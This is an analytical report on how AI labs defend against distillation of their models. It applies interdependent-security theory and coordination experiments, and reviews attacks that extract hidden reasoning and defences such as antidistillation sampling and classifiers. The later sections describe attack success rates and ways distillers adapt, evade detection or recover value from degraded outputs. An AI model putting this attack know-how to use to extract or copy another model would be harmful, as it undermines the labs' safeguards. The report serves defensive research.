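A cut in defences that spreads from B to A and C is an example of what economists call interdependent security. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) introduced the idea with airlines deciding whether to screen baggage for bombs. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but a bag that another airline failed to screen may still transfer to its plane.

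In their example, an airline that doesn't screen has a 10 per cent chance of loading a bomb directly, and any airline has a 20 per cent chance of receiving one from another airline that doesn't screen. An explosion costs 1,000 and screening costs 95. If the other airline screens, screening saves an expected 100, which is more than it costs. If the other airline doesn't, screening saves only 80, because one time in five a transferred bomb would have destroyed the plane anyway. So either both airlines screen or neither does. Each bears a cost of 95 if both screen and an expected cost of 280 if neither does, but neither gains by being the only one to screen.

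The calculation assumes that a second explosion adds nothing to the loss. This fits extraction fairly well, because once a rival has learned an ability from one lab, a leak of the same ability from another changes little. A lab therefore gains less from guarding its model if the others leave theirs unguarded.

Kunreuther and Heal's computer-network case fits extraction even better. A dangerous bag can harm only one plane, but one infected machine can infect every other machine on a network. Similarly, a leak from one lab strengthens a rival that competes with all the other labs. With ten machines and the same figures as before, an owner saves only about 13 by protecting a machine if nobody else protects theirs, and the saving tends to zero as the network grows.

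A small incentive can be enough to get the whole group to invest. In the two-airline example, a tax of just over 15 on any airline that didn't screen, or a subsidy of the same size for any that did, would make screening worthwhile even for an airline that expected the other not to screen. In a follow-up paper, *Interdependent Security: A General Model*, Heal and Kunreuther find that the smallest coalition whose investment would tip everyone else into investing is also the cheapest one to win over.

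Tipping has limits when costs differ, though. With the figures above, an airline would always screen if it cost 75 and never if it cost 105, whatever the others did. A lab that loses many customers through strict checks may likewise never adopt them, whatever other labs do.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve economists, models a newer setting in which firms' AI agents can spread an attack from one firm to another. In the model, firms also invest too little in prevention, and the shortfall grows with how far the harm can spread.

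### Displacement predicts too much

Kunreuther and Heal's paper treats burglary as a separate case from airline bombing. A burglar looks for the least careful target, whereas their bomber does not. If a house has an alarm and a sign advertising it, the thief goes to a neighbour's house instead. This is displacement, the shift of an attacker to other targets when one target becomes harder. It means that the alarm's owner ignores a harm to others rather than a benefit.

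Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, call the resulting contest the weakest-target game. In its simplest version, the attack on the least protected player always succeeds. No fixed set of protection levels is stable, because the least protected player wants to move just above the next one, and a player well above the bottom is spending more than it needs to. Players therefore have to randomize how much they protect themselves, and for almost all settings of the game they spend more than would be best for the group.

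Suppose two identical labs each lose 3 if they are the target, and full effort also costs 3. In equilibrium, each lab picks its effort at random, with every level from zero to full equally likely, so the two spend 1.5 each on average. One of them is still attacked and loses 3, so their combined cost averages 6. It would be barely more than 3 if one lab made no effort and the other made the bare minimum. The extra 3 only determines which lab is attacked.

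In a second version of the game, a well-protected player can fend off the attacker even if it is the weakest target. If protection costs no more than insurance, the only pure-strategy equilibrium is for everyone to protect fully, and nobody is harmed. Open-weight models could also end the race between labs. Once A and B have protected their models enough that the distiller would gain more from a free open-weight model, it has no reason to target either lab.

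How much of this applies to extraction depends on what a lab still loses when the distiller copies another lab's model instead. Unlike a burglar who robs the neighbour, a distiller who copies another lab can still harm the first one by becoming a stronger rival. In the choice-of-source model, if A alone raises its defences from 0 to 2, the distiller moves to B and gains 9 instead of 10, so A faces a rival almost as strong as before. A therefore has little reason to spend heavily on pushing distillers towards B unless being the source harms it in some additional way. It may, for example if fraudulent traffic ties up A's computers or the copy reproduces something distinctive about A's model. The pressure to overinvest is probably real for the harms that come from being the source and weak for the rest of the loss.

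Displacement also makes success hard to measure. According to early evidence Anthropic published in October 2026, its new methods cut the data distillers harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 per cent. A lab would see the same fall whether the distillers gave up or switched to other labs' models, which are nearly opposite outcomes for those labs.

An attacker can avoid only the defences it can see. Kunreuther and Heal contrast the alarm sign with LoJack, a car-recovery system that thieves cannot detect. Thieves who can't tell which cars have it have reason to steal fewer cars overall. Kunreuther and Heal cite a 1998 study by Ayres and Levitt, which found that in high-crime areas an additional LoJack was worth up to 15 times its cost to society, while the buyer got less than a tenth of the benefit. Because buyers don't account for the effects on others, they invest too little in hidden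 protection and may invest too much in visible protection, which sends thieves to other targets.

Labs use both kinds of defence. Identity checks are like the alarm sign because a distiller knows about them before choosing a lab. Secretly degraded answers are closer to LoJack, because a distiller that cannot tell which lab is spoiling its data has reason to trust none of them. This supports the secrecy that American agencies recommended in September 2026, though honest customers would have the same doubts. The effect would be weaker if distillers could easily test the answers they collect.

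### "The Adversarial Discount" and both errors at once

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, argues that defenders can spend too much on one kind of security and too little on another at the same time. The formal part of the paper has one attacker and one defender, who both invest in AI tools. The chance of a breach is

q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)].

Here q₀ is the chance before either side invests, and h is the attacker's potency, which grows with its investment. The defender invests d and can process a range s of warning signals, and δ measures how well each unit of defence works. As the attacker adapts, δ falls, and this loss is the "adversarial discount" of the title.

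Suppose the chance of a breach starts at one in two. With δ and s both equal to 1, one unit of defence lowers it to one in three. If the attacker then becomes 1.5 times as potent and halves δ, the chance returns to one in two. Stronger defences also give the attacker more to gain from adapting, so some of the defender's spending provokes the attacker to adapt. Labs therefore can't assume that a classifier will keep working as well as it did at release.

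Bono then has the defender divide its ability to process signals among several entry points. With ten entry points, a unit of extra attack is ten times as effective, relative to a unit of extra defence, as it is with one. If everything the defender learns at one point also helps at the others, this tenfold disadvantage disappears. If only a tenth of it carries over, the disadvantage still falls to about fivefold. The results assume identical entry points and leave out the cost of linking the signals.

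Bono finds the double error in a model with many defenders and an attacker that picks the firm with the highest expected value, which is the value of the prize times the chance of a breach. Firms spend too much on private defence because it pushes the attacker towards other firms. Some campaigns can be seen only by combining signals from many firms, but this combined detection is a public good, so firms provide too little of it. A planner would move money from private defence to combined detection.

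Bono argues for both conclusions but states clearly that they are not an equilibrium derived for many defenders. The claim about shared detection applies more easily to extraction, because it requires only that distillers spread their work over several labs. The claim of overinvestment requires that a displaced attacker stop harming the firm that displaced it, and a displaced distiller may still produce a strong rival.

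Shared detection may even work particularly well against extraction. Bono suggests that a defender who links signals well will push attackers from complex campaigns to simpler ones that leave fewer traces, although determined attackers will not give up. A hacker may need only one quiet way in, but a distiller needs many answers and collects fewer of them in a quieter campaign.

### Customers who prefer the less guarded lab

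In the model so far, each unit of defence costs a lab the same whatever its competitors do. But customers who dislike a lab's defences can switch only if a competitor's are less strict, so the cost of defending depends on what competitors do.

Competition may already have affected how much reasoning labs show. OpenAI hid its models' reasoning to stop rivals from training on it, according to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3's reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Then the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that showed all of its reasoning, and in February 2025 OpenAI began showing a more detailed version of the reasoning in its o3-mini model. OpenAI gave a different explanation in TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, saying that users had told it that seeing the reasoning helped them trust the answers. It also said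 that the raw text would stay hidden, which preserved its main defence.

Google met similar resistance when it replaced the raw reasoning in AI Studio, its tool for developers, with summaries. One developer in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's forum, promised to use other models for every application unless the raw text came back. Another said they now found R1 more valuable than Gemini. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that Google replied that raw reasoning was clearly valuable to developers and that it could explore bringing it back to AI Studio.

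Users have also threatened to leave over identity checks. Marble decided to leave Claude because of them, and The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026) collected comments from users who said they would rather cancel than prove who they were. These users chose to complain in public, and nobody knows how many of them left. The checks also serve other purposes, such as keeping minors out, so any loss of users can't be attributed entirely to preventing extraction.

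The timing of the checks matters more than the complaints. According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese report *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, Anthropic told users on 10 June 2026 that identity checks would start in July, and ChatGPT users began to see requests for them a week after the announcement. When the two most popular suppliers tighten their rules together, customers who object to both have fewer alternatives. As in the airline example, strict checks may be affordable if every lab has them but too expensive for a lab that adopts them alone. In either case, customers can still switch to open-weight models.

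Fear of a false accusation gives business customers a further reason to prefer a relaxed supplier. In November 2026 an anonymous poster on the forum Hacker News wrote that Anthropic had accused the poster's company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The poster suspected that the alarm came from automated tests the company ran whenever it changed its AI settings. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) stresses that nothing in the story has been proved. Even an unproved story can make a business want a second supplier.

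Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, offer a formal account of when an incumbent will accept the cost of being less open. Their incumbent sells model access to a deployer, a firm that builds an application on the model, and a competing developer arrives in the second period. Openness here means the information, tools and rights that make a model easier to adapt. It attracts more use now, but it also makes the newcomer's model easier to adapt later. Meanwhile, the deployer gains experience that helps only with the incumbent's model. It stays with the incumbent in the second period if

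kQ₁ ≥ η₁,

where η₁ is the incumbent's openness in the first period, Q₁ is how much the deployer used the model, and k is how much it learned from each unit of use.

If k is low, the incumbent would have to be very closed to keep the deployer and would lose too much business now, so it charges a high fee, opens up fully and lets the deployer leave. If k is moderate, it restricts openness to keep the deployer and still charges the high fee. If k is high, it charges a low fee, which encourages so much use that the deployer stays even though the incumbent is fairly open. Using the paper's formulas and the values from one of its illustrations, the incumbent starts restricting openness at a k of about 0.19, where openness falls from 1.5 to about 0.3. It switches to the low fee at about 0.24, where openness jumps from 0.4 to 1.1.

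An incumbent thus defends when its customers are loyal enough to be worth keeping, but not so loyal that a low price alone would keep them. If much of a deployer's experience with one model also helps with others, the deployer is harder to keep and restriction is less likely to be profitable. Aggregators that let software developers switch models easily could well have this effect.

Xu and colleagues did not write about extraction, and they assume that both developers' models are equally capable and that the newcomer does not train on the incumbent's outputs. But a lab deciding whether to hide its reasoning traces faces a similar choice between attracting customers today and helping a rival tomorrow. If the logic carries over, a lab with few loyal customers has the strongest incentive to show its reasoning and the weakest incentive to check who is reading it. In the choice-of-source model,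 one such lab is enough to undo much of the others' defence, provided its model is better than the free ones.

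## Experiments with people playing weakest-link and best-shot games

Theorists often assume that identical labs under the weakest-link rule will reach the best of the many equilibria. Economists have tested this by paying people, mostly students, to play games with the same structure. Whether players reach the best equilibrium depends heavily on how many people play.

### Two players and three rules

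In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), Harrison and Hirshleifer tested Hirshleifer's prediction that, of the three rules, weakest link leads to the least free riding and best shot to the most. Pairs of players contributed to a shared good under each rule.

When players moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the predictions under all three rules. Taking turns makes the weakest-link game much easier because, as in Varian's model, a first player who contributes generously can expect the second to match them. Under best shot, the first player can contribute nothing and leave the second to contribute. When players submitted sealed bids at the same time, Harrison and Hirshleifer found only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal.

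A later two-person experiment, *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*, found that taking turns lowered total contributions under the total-effort rule, as Varian predicted. But some second players punished a stingy first player by giving less than their own interest called for, and first players did not gain the predicted advantage. So if a large lab announced that it would do nothing, a resentful medium lab might do less too, and the large lab's strategy could fail.

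### The minimum-effort game

Coordinating is easier in pairs than in larger groups, and van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) also tested groups of 14 to 16 students in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991) describes the rules in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. In each round, every student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. The table gives the payoffs in dollars.

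| Own effort | Lowest is 1 | Lowest is 2 | Lowest is 3 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 5 | Lowest is 6 | Lowest is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | | | | | | |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | | | | | |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | | | | |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | | | |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | | |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.30 |

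Any of the seven choices is an equilibrium if every player makes it. The best equilibrium pays each player $1.30 and the worst pays $0.70. In theory, the weakest-link rule should work best in this case, because the players are identical and all prefer the same outcome.

The students' first choices of effort varied widely, but after the third round the lowest effort was 1 in all seven groups. Within ten rounds, 72 per cent of the students had dropped to 1.

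The students seem to have understood the game. When the researchers made effort free, 84 per cent chose 7 in the first round, and 96 per cent were choosing it by the fifth. The researchers then brought back the 10-cent cost, and within five rounds 84 per cent were choosing 1, even though they had just seen almost everyone choose 7.

With the same payoffs, 90 per cent of players who kept the same partner were choosing 7 within seven rounds. When the researchers reshuffled the pairs after every round, choices drifted without a clear trend. A high choice is worthwhile with a lasting partner because it may encourage that partner to choose high in the next round.

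Crawford attributes the contrast between large and small groups to uncertainty about what other players will do. A player who chooses 7 risks getting only 10 cents, while a player who chooses 1 is sure of 70. If these were the only two options, 7 would be the better choice only if the chance that everyone else also chose 7 was at least one half. Assuming that the others choose independently, a player in a pair needs 50 per cent confidence that their partner will choose 7. The confidence needed in each of the other players rises to about 71 per cent in a group of three, 84 per cent in a group of five, and more than 95 per cent in a group of sixteen.

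The weakest-link rule also contributes to the problem. In a related experiment, Van Huyck and colleagues based payoffs on the group's median effort instead of its lowest. Groups of nine then stayed near their first-round median, whether it was high or low. Labs may be in a similar position when a distiller needs more answers than any one lab will provide, because one careless lab then does not undo the others' work.

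### How many players are too many

*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber 2006) collects results from several versions of this game. The table shows how groups of each size did in the fifth round.

| Players in group | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 2 to 6 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
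| 6 | 10 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The number of leading AI labs is in the range where groups go from succeeding to failing at coordination. Gillet and Van Vugt write that the prediction of efficient play also does well with three players, but that seems generous, since ten of the 27 three-player groups fell to the lowest level. In the earlier calculation, three labs with equal stakes lost nothing under the weakest-link rule because they were assumed to reach their best equilibrium. Fewer than one in five groups of three students reached it, so the zero loss is better read as the best that equal labs could achieve than as a forecast.

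The ranking of the three rules also changes when groups are larger and everyone chooses at the same time. In *Excludability*, Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015) put 272 economics students in fixed teams of four for 20 rounds. Each student kept what they did not contribute and received twice the team's output, which was the lowest, average or highest contribution, depending on the rule. Teams produced 13 per cent of the maximum under the weakest-link rule, 31 per cent under the average rule and 79 per cent under best shot, the reverse of Hirshleifer's order.

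The best-shot teams could have reached full output with one student contributing everything, which would make the average contribution 25 per cent. They contributed 35 per cent on average and still fell short of full output, because in some rounds several students contributed and in others nobody contributed enough.

### What brings effort back up

In the Texas experiment, students raised their effort as soon as it became free, but lowered it again when the cost returned. Weber suggests that managers could temporarily change the payoffs to help a group coordinate. But the students' relapse suggests that labs might also relax strict customer checks once a temporary subsidy for them ended.

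Weber cites evidence that communication helps small groups coordinate, but coordination remains difficult in large groups even when people can communicate. *Punishment Fosters Efficiency in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (Le Lec, Matthey and Rydval, 2012) compared free communication with fines, both introduced after groups had played for a while. Players could see one another's efforts and pay to fine someone, and each fine cost its target twice as much as it cost the punisher. Most groups began badly. Fines raised efficiency substantially, while the chance to communicate brought no permanent improvement.

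Letting players see more of each other's choices is not enough either. Van Huyck and colleagues announced every player's choice in some sessions, instead of only the lowest, and this seems to have made little difference. A shared group identity may help more. Chen and Chen found that players with a strong shared identity learned to reach the high-effort equilibrium, under payoffs that led players without one to the low-effort equilibrium.

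A record of past success can help a group keep effort high as it grows. Weber started with pairs and added students, usually one at a time, until there were twelve. In nine sessions, newcomers saw the lowest effort from every earlier round. Three of these groups kept everyone at 7 up to twelve players, and two others held at 5 and 3, respectively, for most of their time at full size. The remaining four ended up at 1. In three other sessions, newcomers saw no history, and the lowest effort was 1 by the time the group had eight members. Five groups that started with twelve players also fell to 1.

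There were few groups, and if each counts as one observation, chance alone would about one time in ten produce a difference as large as the one between the groups with a visible history and those that started at full size. Weber also had four students manage the growth of a group. All four expanded too fast and saw effort fall. Two of them started again more slowly and reached twelve players with lowest efforts of 6 and 7.

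Excluding the least generous players produced the strongest results. Croson and colleagues took away the lowest contributor's share of the team's output. In one version the share was lost, and in another the remaining members received it as a bonus. The table shows average contributions as a percentage of what the students could have given, with the team's output in brackets.

| Rule | No exclusion | Lowest contributor's share lost | Share goes to the others |
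|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 31% (31%) | 88% (88%) | 97% (97%) |
| Weakest link | 22% (13%) | 44% (26%) | 77% (61%) |
| Best shot | 35% (79%) | 99% (100%) | 94% (100%) |

Exclusion alone had little effect under the weakest-link rule, and the effect was not statistically significant. The excluded player still set the output for everyone, so the others soon cut back too. The bonus helped because it rewarded students for giving more than the lowest contributor. Under best shot the bonus was harmful because nearly everyone contributed when one player could have supplied the good alone. Teams earned 75 per cent of the possible total, compared with 81 per cent without exclusion.

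In Croson and colleagues' experiment, players who were shut out could still lower the others' results. Riedl and co-authors removed this weakness by letting players choose whom to interact with. Low performers learned to do better, and groups of every size tested reached the best equilibrium. Players earned 40 to 60 per cent more than in games without this choice.

Labs can copy only part of this remedy. They can stop sharing indicators with a careless competitor, but they cannot stop a distiller from buying answers from that competitor's model, so the competitor still lowers everyone's protection. Refusing to share indicators with labs that investigate too little may also lead several labs to pay for the same investigation, which is the waste seen in best-shot games.

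### From students to labs

Students played for small sums. A Texas student could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session, while a lab may have a large part of its business at stake. Higher stakes should make people think harder, but they don't remove the problem. In the minimum-effort game, a player choosing between 7 and 1 should choose 7 only if the probability that everyone else will choose 7 is greater than the cost of a unit of effort divided by its benefit. That ratio is one half, and multiplying all the payoffs by a million doesn't change it.

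The ratio of cost to benefit matters much more. If effort cost a tenth of its benefit, a player in a group of five would need to be about 56 per cent confident that each of the others will make the effort, instead of 84 per cent. Labs are therefore more likely to sustain cheap defences, such as checking whether accounts share payment details, than identity checks that drive customers away.

Labs also differ from one another, whereas the students in the minimum-effort game had identical payoffs. The experiments therefore leave out one of the main obstacles, a small lab that prefers low effort however much it trusts the others. But Cherry, Cotten and Kroll (2013), in *Heterogeneity, Coordination and the Provision of Best-Shot Public Goods*, found that differences between players made best-shot groups more efficient, though not always because the players coordinated better. Labs may likewise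 come to expect whichever lab has the most to lose to lead the search for distillers.

The experiments have no attacker. A careless student lowers everyone's earnings immediately and by a known amount, whereas a distiller may use a lab's answers for months before anyone notices. The distiller can also change its methods, so defences that worked last year may not work now. But the collapse to minimum effort may exaggerate the danger to a leading lab's newest abilities, which it can protect without anyone's help.

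Labs deal with one another for years, so they are more like the pairs that stayed together than the pairs that were reshuffled. They also have no known last round. This matters because effort fell in one of the final two rounds in several of Weber's sessions, perhaps because some students wanted to do better than the others before the game ended.

Repeated dealings help only if each side can see what the other did. The students learned the group's lowest effort after every round, but labs see only some of each other's defences. Anyone who opens an account can find out how strict a lab's identity checks are, so one lab can tighten its checks and wait to see whether the others follow, much as Harrison and Hirshleifer's second players responded to the first players. Classifiers and secretly degraded answers are harder for competitors to observe. A lab that spends less on them can go unnoticed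 for a long time, so its competitors have less reason to trust that it is doing its part.

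## Tests of technical defences against distillation

In the three-lab example, every 0.69 units of effort halved the chance of extraction, however much effort a lab had already made. The trade-off is less simple for real defences, but experiments can help to estimate it by measuring how much a defence reduces what a copier learns and how much it takes away from honest customers. The labs have published much more about the copiers than about the customers.

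### Attacks on OpenAI's own models

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, reports how often AI attackers extracted reasoning that the company's models were supposed to hide. Against GPT-6 Astra, with the defences it had at its release in September, attacks succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time when they targeted reasoning from an earlier request and 22.9 per cent when they targeted reasoning from the current request. Against GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November with updated defences, the rates were 0.2 and 0.9 per cent.

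The rates are averages over six attacking models, according to *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞. Each model had access only to what an outside customer would see and changed its approach as the answers came in, which makes the test harder to pass than a fixed list of known attacks.

The success rate of the attack on earlier requests fell from 54.0 per cent in September to 0.2 per cent in November, so the number of attempts needed for each success rose from about 1.85 to 500, a factor of 270. But a distiller will use whichever attack works better, and in November that was the attack on current requests, which takes about 111 attempts. The number of attempts needed for each stolen trace therefore rose only about sixtyfold.

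These rates differ from the chance of extraction in Varian's model. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at a success rate of 0.2 per cent has an 86 per cent chance of getting at least one trace. But a distiller wants many thousands of traces, so the number of attempts per trace matters more than whether it gets any at all. Failed attempts also give the lab more chances to detect the attacker, and OpenAI runs a second layer of defence that looks for linked accounts and bans them.

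The model and its defences changed at the same time, so the comparison cannot show how much of the fall came from the defences. OpenAI has begun to apply some of the new defences to GPT-6 Astra, and repeating the test on that model would help to separate their effect from that of the model change.

### What the hidden reasoning is worth to a student

Hiding a model's exact reasoning is worthwhile only if a student model learns much less without it. OpenAI tested this with an Astra-class teacher that worked on programming and defensive security tasks. It trained two copies of the same model as students, one on the reasoning summaries that customers can see and the other on the exact traces. It then gave both some light reinforcement learning (training by rewarded trial and error) and tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known software flaws, and SEC-bench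 Pro, another security test.

The table gives their scores in per cent. The students could use up to about 520,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to reason about a problem, except in the last row, where the limit was about 16,000.

| Test | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
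| ExploitBench, after | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| ExploitBench, after, with little room to reason | 18.0 | 13.6 |

Exact traces clearly helped when the student had plenty of room to reason. The student trained on summaries did better when room was short, perhaps because learning to reason at length is a disadvantage there. Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) also notes that the advantage of exact traces held at the higher budgets after reinforcement learning. A copier that wants a cheap, fast model may therefore lose little when a lab hides its traces.

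Even with plenty of room, the student trained on summaries scored 73 per cent as high as the other student on ExploitBench and 80 per cent as high on SEC-bench Pro. On these tests, perfect secrecy would therefore have lowered the copier's score by 20 to 27 per cent. Reinforcement learning raised the SEC-bench Pro score of the student trained on summaries from 1.5 to 30.6 per cent, and a copier does this training on its own computers, where no lab can block it. How much the summaries themselves taught is unclear, because measuring that would take a third student trained on neither the summaries nor the other student's material.

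In experiments by Allouah and colleagues, student models learned something from commercial models' summaries even without any selection of the most useful examples. Javaheri and colleagues found that some defences that look effective straight after distillation lose their effect once the student is trained further. OpenAI concluded from its own comparison that protecting the traces limits how much ability a copier gains, and it plans to repeat the comparison with other students and training procedures.

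### A defence against a student that adapts

A lab that wants to show its model's reasoning can alter the text so that another model trained on it learns less. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed doing this as the lab's model generates the text. At each step, the method lowers the odds of the words that would most help train a small model, which stands in for the one the copier is training.

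Allouah and colleagues treat the problem as a game. Let v be the value of an answer as a training example. The teacher may change its answers, but only within a distance ε of the original ones, so that customers still get good service. The student may favour some of the released answers over others, but its selection must stay within a distance ρ of what the teacher released. The outcome is

V(ε, ρ) = min max E[v],

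where the teacher chooses its answers to make the average value as small as possible, and the student then chooses its selection to make that value as large as possible. If ρ is zero, the student is passive and learns equally from everything. Earlier tests of defences assumed a student of this kind.

For any measure of v, the teacher's best reply is to multiply the original probability of each answer by e^(−λv), where λ sets the strength of the defence. The more useful an answer is to a copier, the rarer it becomes. Antidistillation sampling approximates this rule with a version of v that is expensive to calculate. Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper one, the gap between how likely the teacher finds an answer and how likely a small proxy student finds it. The rule then becomes

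released model ∝ teacher^(1−γ) × proxy^γ,

which they call a product of experts.

Suppose only two words are possible, and the teacher would choose the first 90 per cent of the time while the proxy would choose it 30 per cent of the time. At γ = 0.65, the released model chooses it 55 per cent of the time. The defence pulls the teacher towards a weaker model, so some loss of quality for customers is part of the design.

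The experiments used a teacher with 7 billion weights and a student with 3 billion, tested on school maths word problems (the GSM8K benchmark) and harder competition problems (MATH). The table shows the percentage of problems solved and how long the teacher took to write its answers compared with an undefended teacher.

| Problems | Defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Writing time |
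|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0× |
| School | Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| School | Product of experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| Competition | None | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0× |
| Competition | Antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
| Competition | Product of experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

Antidistillation sampling seems to work very well on the school problems against a passive student, whose score falls by 23 points. An adaptive student loses only 5 points, and the teacher also loses 5, which raises its wrong answers from about 13 in every hundred to 18. The product of experts does slightly better, with a loss of 7 points for the adaptive student and 6 for the teacher. Under both defences, honest customers lose about as many correct answers as the copier does.

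On the competition problems, the teacher loses less than two points, but the adaptive student loses only about two. The student's exact loss is uncertain because the results varied between runs.

The defences also make the reasoning less useful to customers who read it. The researchers had another model grade the traces on whether a reader could identify and check each step. Antidistillation sampling lowered the grades more than the product of experts did. A person who graded 30 traces without knowing their source mostly agreed with the model's grades. A separate defence, which rewrites traces after the teacher has finished, could also cause a significant loss of quality.

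The adaptive student in these tests only chose among answers it already had. It could not ask further questions, so a real distiller could probably recover more.

### Defences that try to spare the customer

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria et al., 2026) points out that antidistillation sampling often produces ungrammatical sentences and loops of repeated words. These errors annoy customers and help anyone copying the model identify which traces to distrust.

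Their alternative deletes a few sentences from the finished trace. Earlier research found that some sentences, often those where a model plans its next step or doubts its last one, have an unusually strong influence on the rest of the reasoning. To check whether students learn which sentences matter most, Hartman and colleagues ranked the sentences in 128 traces by their importance to a teacher and to a student, then compared the rankings. On mathematics problems, the correlation between the rankings rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after it, and the overlap between their top five sentences rose from 0.33 to 0.41. On general-knowledge questions, the correlation rose from 0.67 to 0.71 and the overlap from 0.23 to 0.31.

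The increases are modest because the two models already agreed on most of the ranking before the student learned anything from the teacher. But the researchers report that removing the sentences consistently hindered students, across two teachers, three sets of questions and four student models. The deletions come after the teacher has finished, so its final answers stay the same. Each trace needs only one extra pass through the teacher, but customers get a trace with steps missing.

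Anthropic's defence blocks suspicious requests and leaves ordinary answers unchanged. 日本時事新聞 reports that the fall of 90 to 99 per cent that Anthropic reported in October applies to the company's own platform. It adds that the measures include a two-stage classifier and wrongly block less than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests.

That error rate is low, but extraction is also rare compared with ordinary use. If one request in 10,000 came from a distiller, a classifier that caught all of them and wrongly blocked 0.1 per cent of the rest would block about ten legitimate requests for each one from a distiller. OpenAI's document gives no rate of wrongly blocked requests, so readers cannot tell from it how the measures behind the fall from 54.0 to 0.2 per cent affected customers.

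### What laboratory tests leave out

OpenAI chose both the attackers and the defences in its tests. A company that depends on extraction can have skilled people try different methods for months and keep the ones that work. It can also get access through a cloud platform or a reseller, or switch to another lab's model. None of the experiments gave the attacker a second model to distill from, so they can't measure how much a defence would shift extraction to other models.

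The student models in the academic tests were also small, and they learned mathematics. Commercial distillers want skills such as programming and running long tasks, and may combine answers from several teacher models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller collects and how much computing power it has for training. Allouah and colleagues used a fixed set of questions, and OpenAI counted successes per attempt, so neither measured how much a patient distiller could gather in total. Anthropic's figure is closer to a total, but it presumably omits distillers that the company fails to recognise.

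Tests of leaked reasoning also don't cover copiers who don't need the reasoning, such as those who use a strong model only to grade answers or clean up training data. No experiment has measured how many honest customers leave because of a defence, though losing them may be the defence's largest cost.

### Whether returns diminish

Returns measured by attack success must diminish, because the success rate against GPT-6.2 Astra can fall by less than one percentage point. The distiller's costs have no such limit, because cutting the success rate for current requests from 0.9 to 0.45 per cent would double the number of attempts the distiller needs, just as cutting it from 50 to 25 per cent would.

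Defences are better measured by how much the student learns, and by that measure the returns to further defence probably diminish quickly. Once a lab has hidden nearly all of its reasoning, the copier still has the summaries and answers, and in OpenAI's tests these were enough for a student to make most of the gains from distillation. The lab can then make the visible text less useful, but in the mathematics experiments this hurt honest customers almost as much as the copier.

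Defence therefore seems to start cheap and become expensive as a lab adds more of it. Varian's model also assumes diminishing returns, but real returns may diminish faster than in the three-lab example. If so, even a lab with a small stake may be willing to pay for the cheap defences, and labs would underinvest mostly in measures that customers notice.

### Who bears the cost

The tests suggest that OpenAI's defence burdens software developers more than people who chat with a model. Many applications shorten old messages, trim the results of outside tools or change settings in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI's service treats each of these as an edit and discards reasoning, so the model has to think again, which takes more time and money and sometimes produces a worse answer. OpenAI advises developers to add to the end of a conversation without rewriting earlier parts, or to compress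 it with OpenAI's own tool, which keeps the later reasoning.

Defences also burden intermediaries, developers and customers. Services that connect other firms directly to OpenAI's models now need its approval in advance, but applications that only have a model built in do not. Anthropic acknowledged that its own measures forced some developers to rebuild parts of their software, and that customers still pay for requests it blocks.

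The cost of a unit of defence in the theory depends on who a lab's customers are. A lab that earns most of its money from developers has more to lose from these measures than one that sells chat subscriptions. Two labs with the same stake in stopping extraction may therefore choose quite different defences.

### Whether other labs can copy a defence

Anyone can use some of the results for free. Allouah and colleagues published their code, and their method needs only the teacher and a small proxy model. OpenAI advises other developers to check both answers and tool requests for leaked reasoning, to keep a record of successful attacks and retest them after every update, and to agree on enforcement standards with their partners. It also shares indicators with other AI providers. If one lab's discovery works for all labs, research on defences is a best-shot good.

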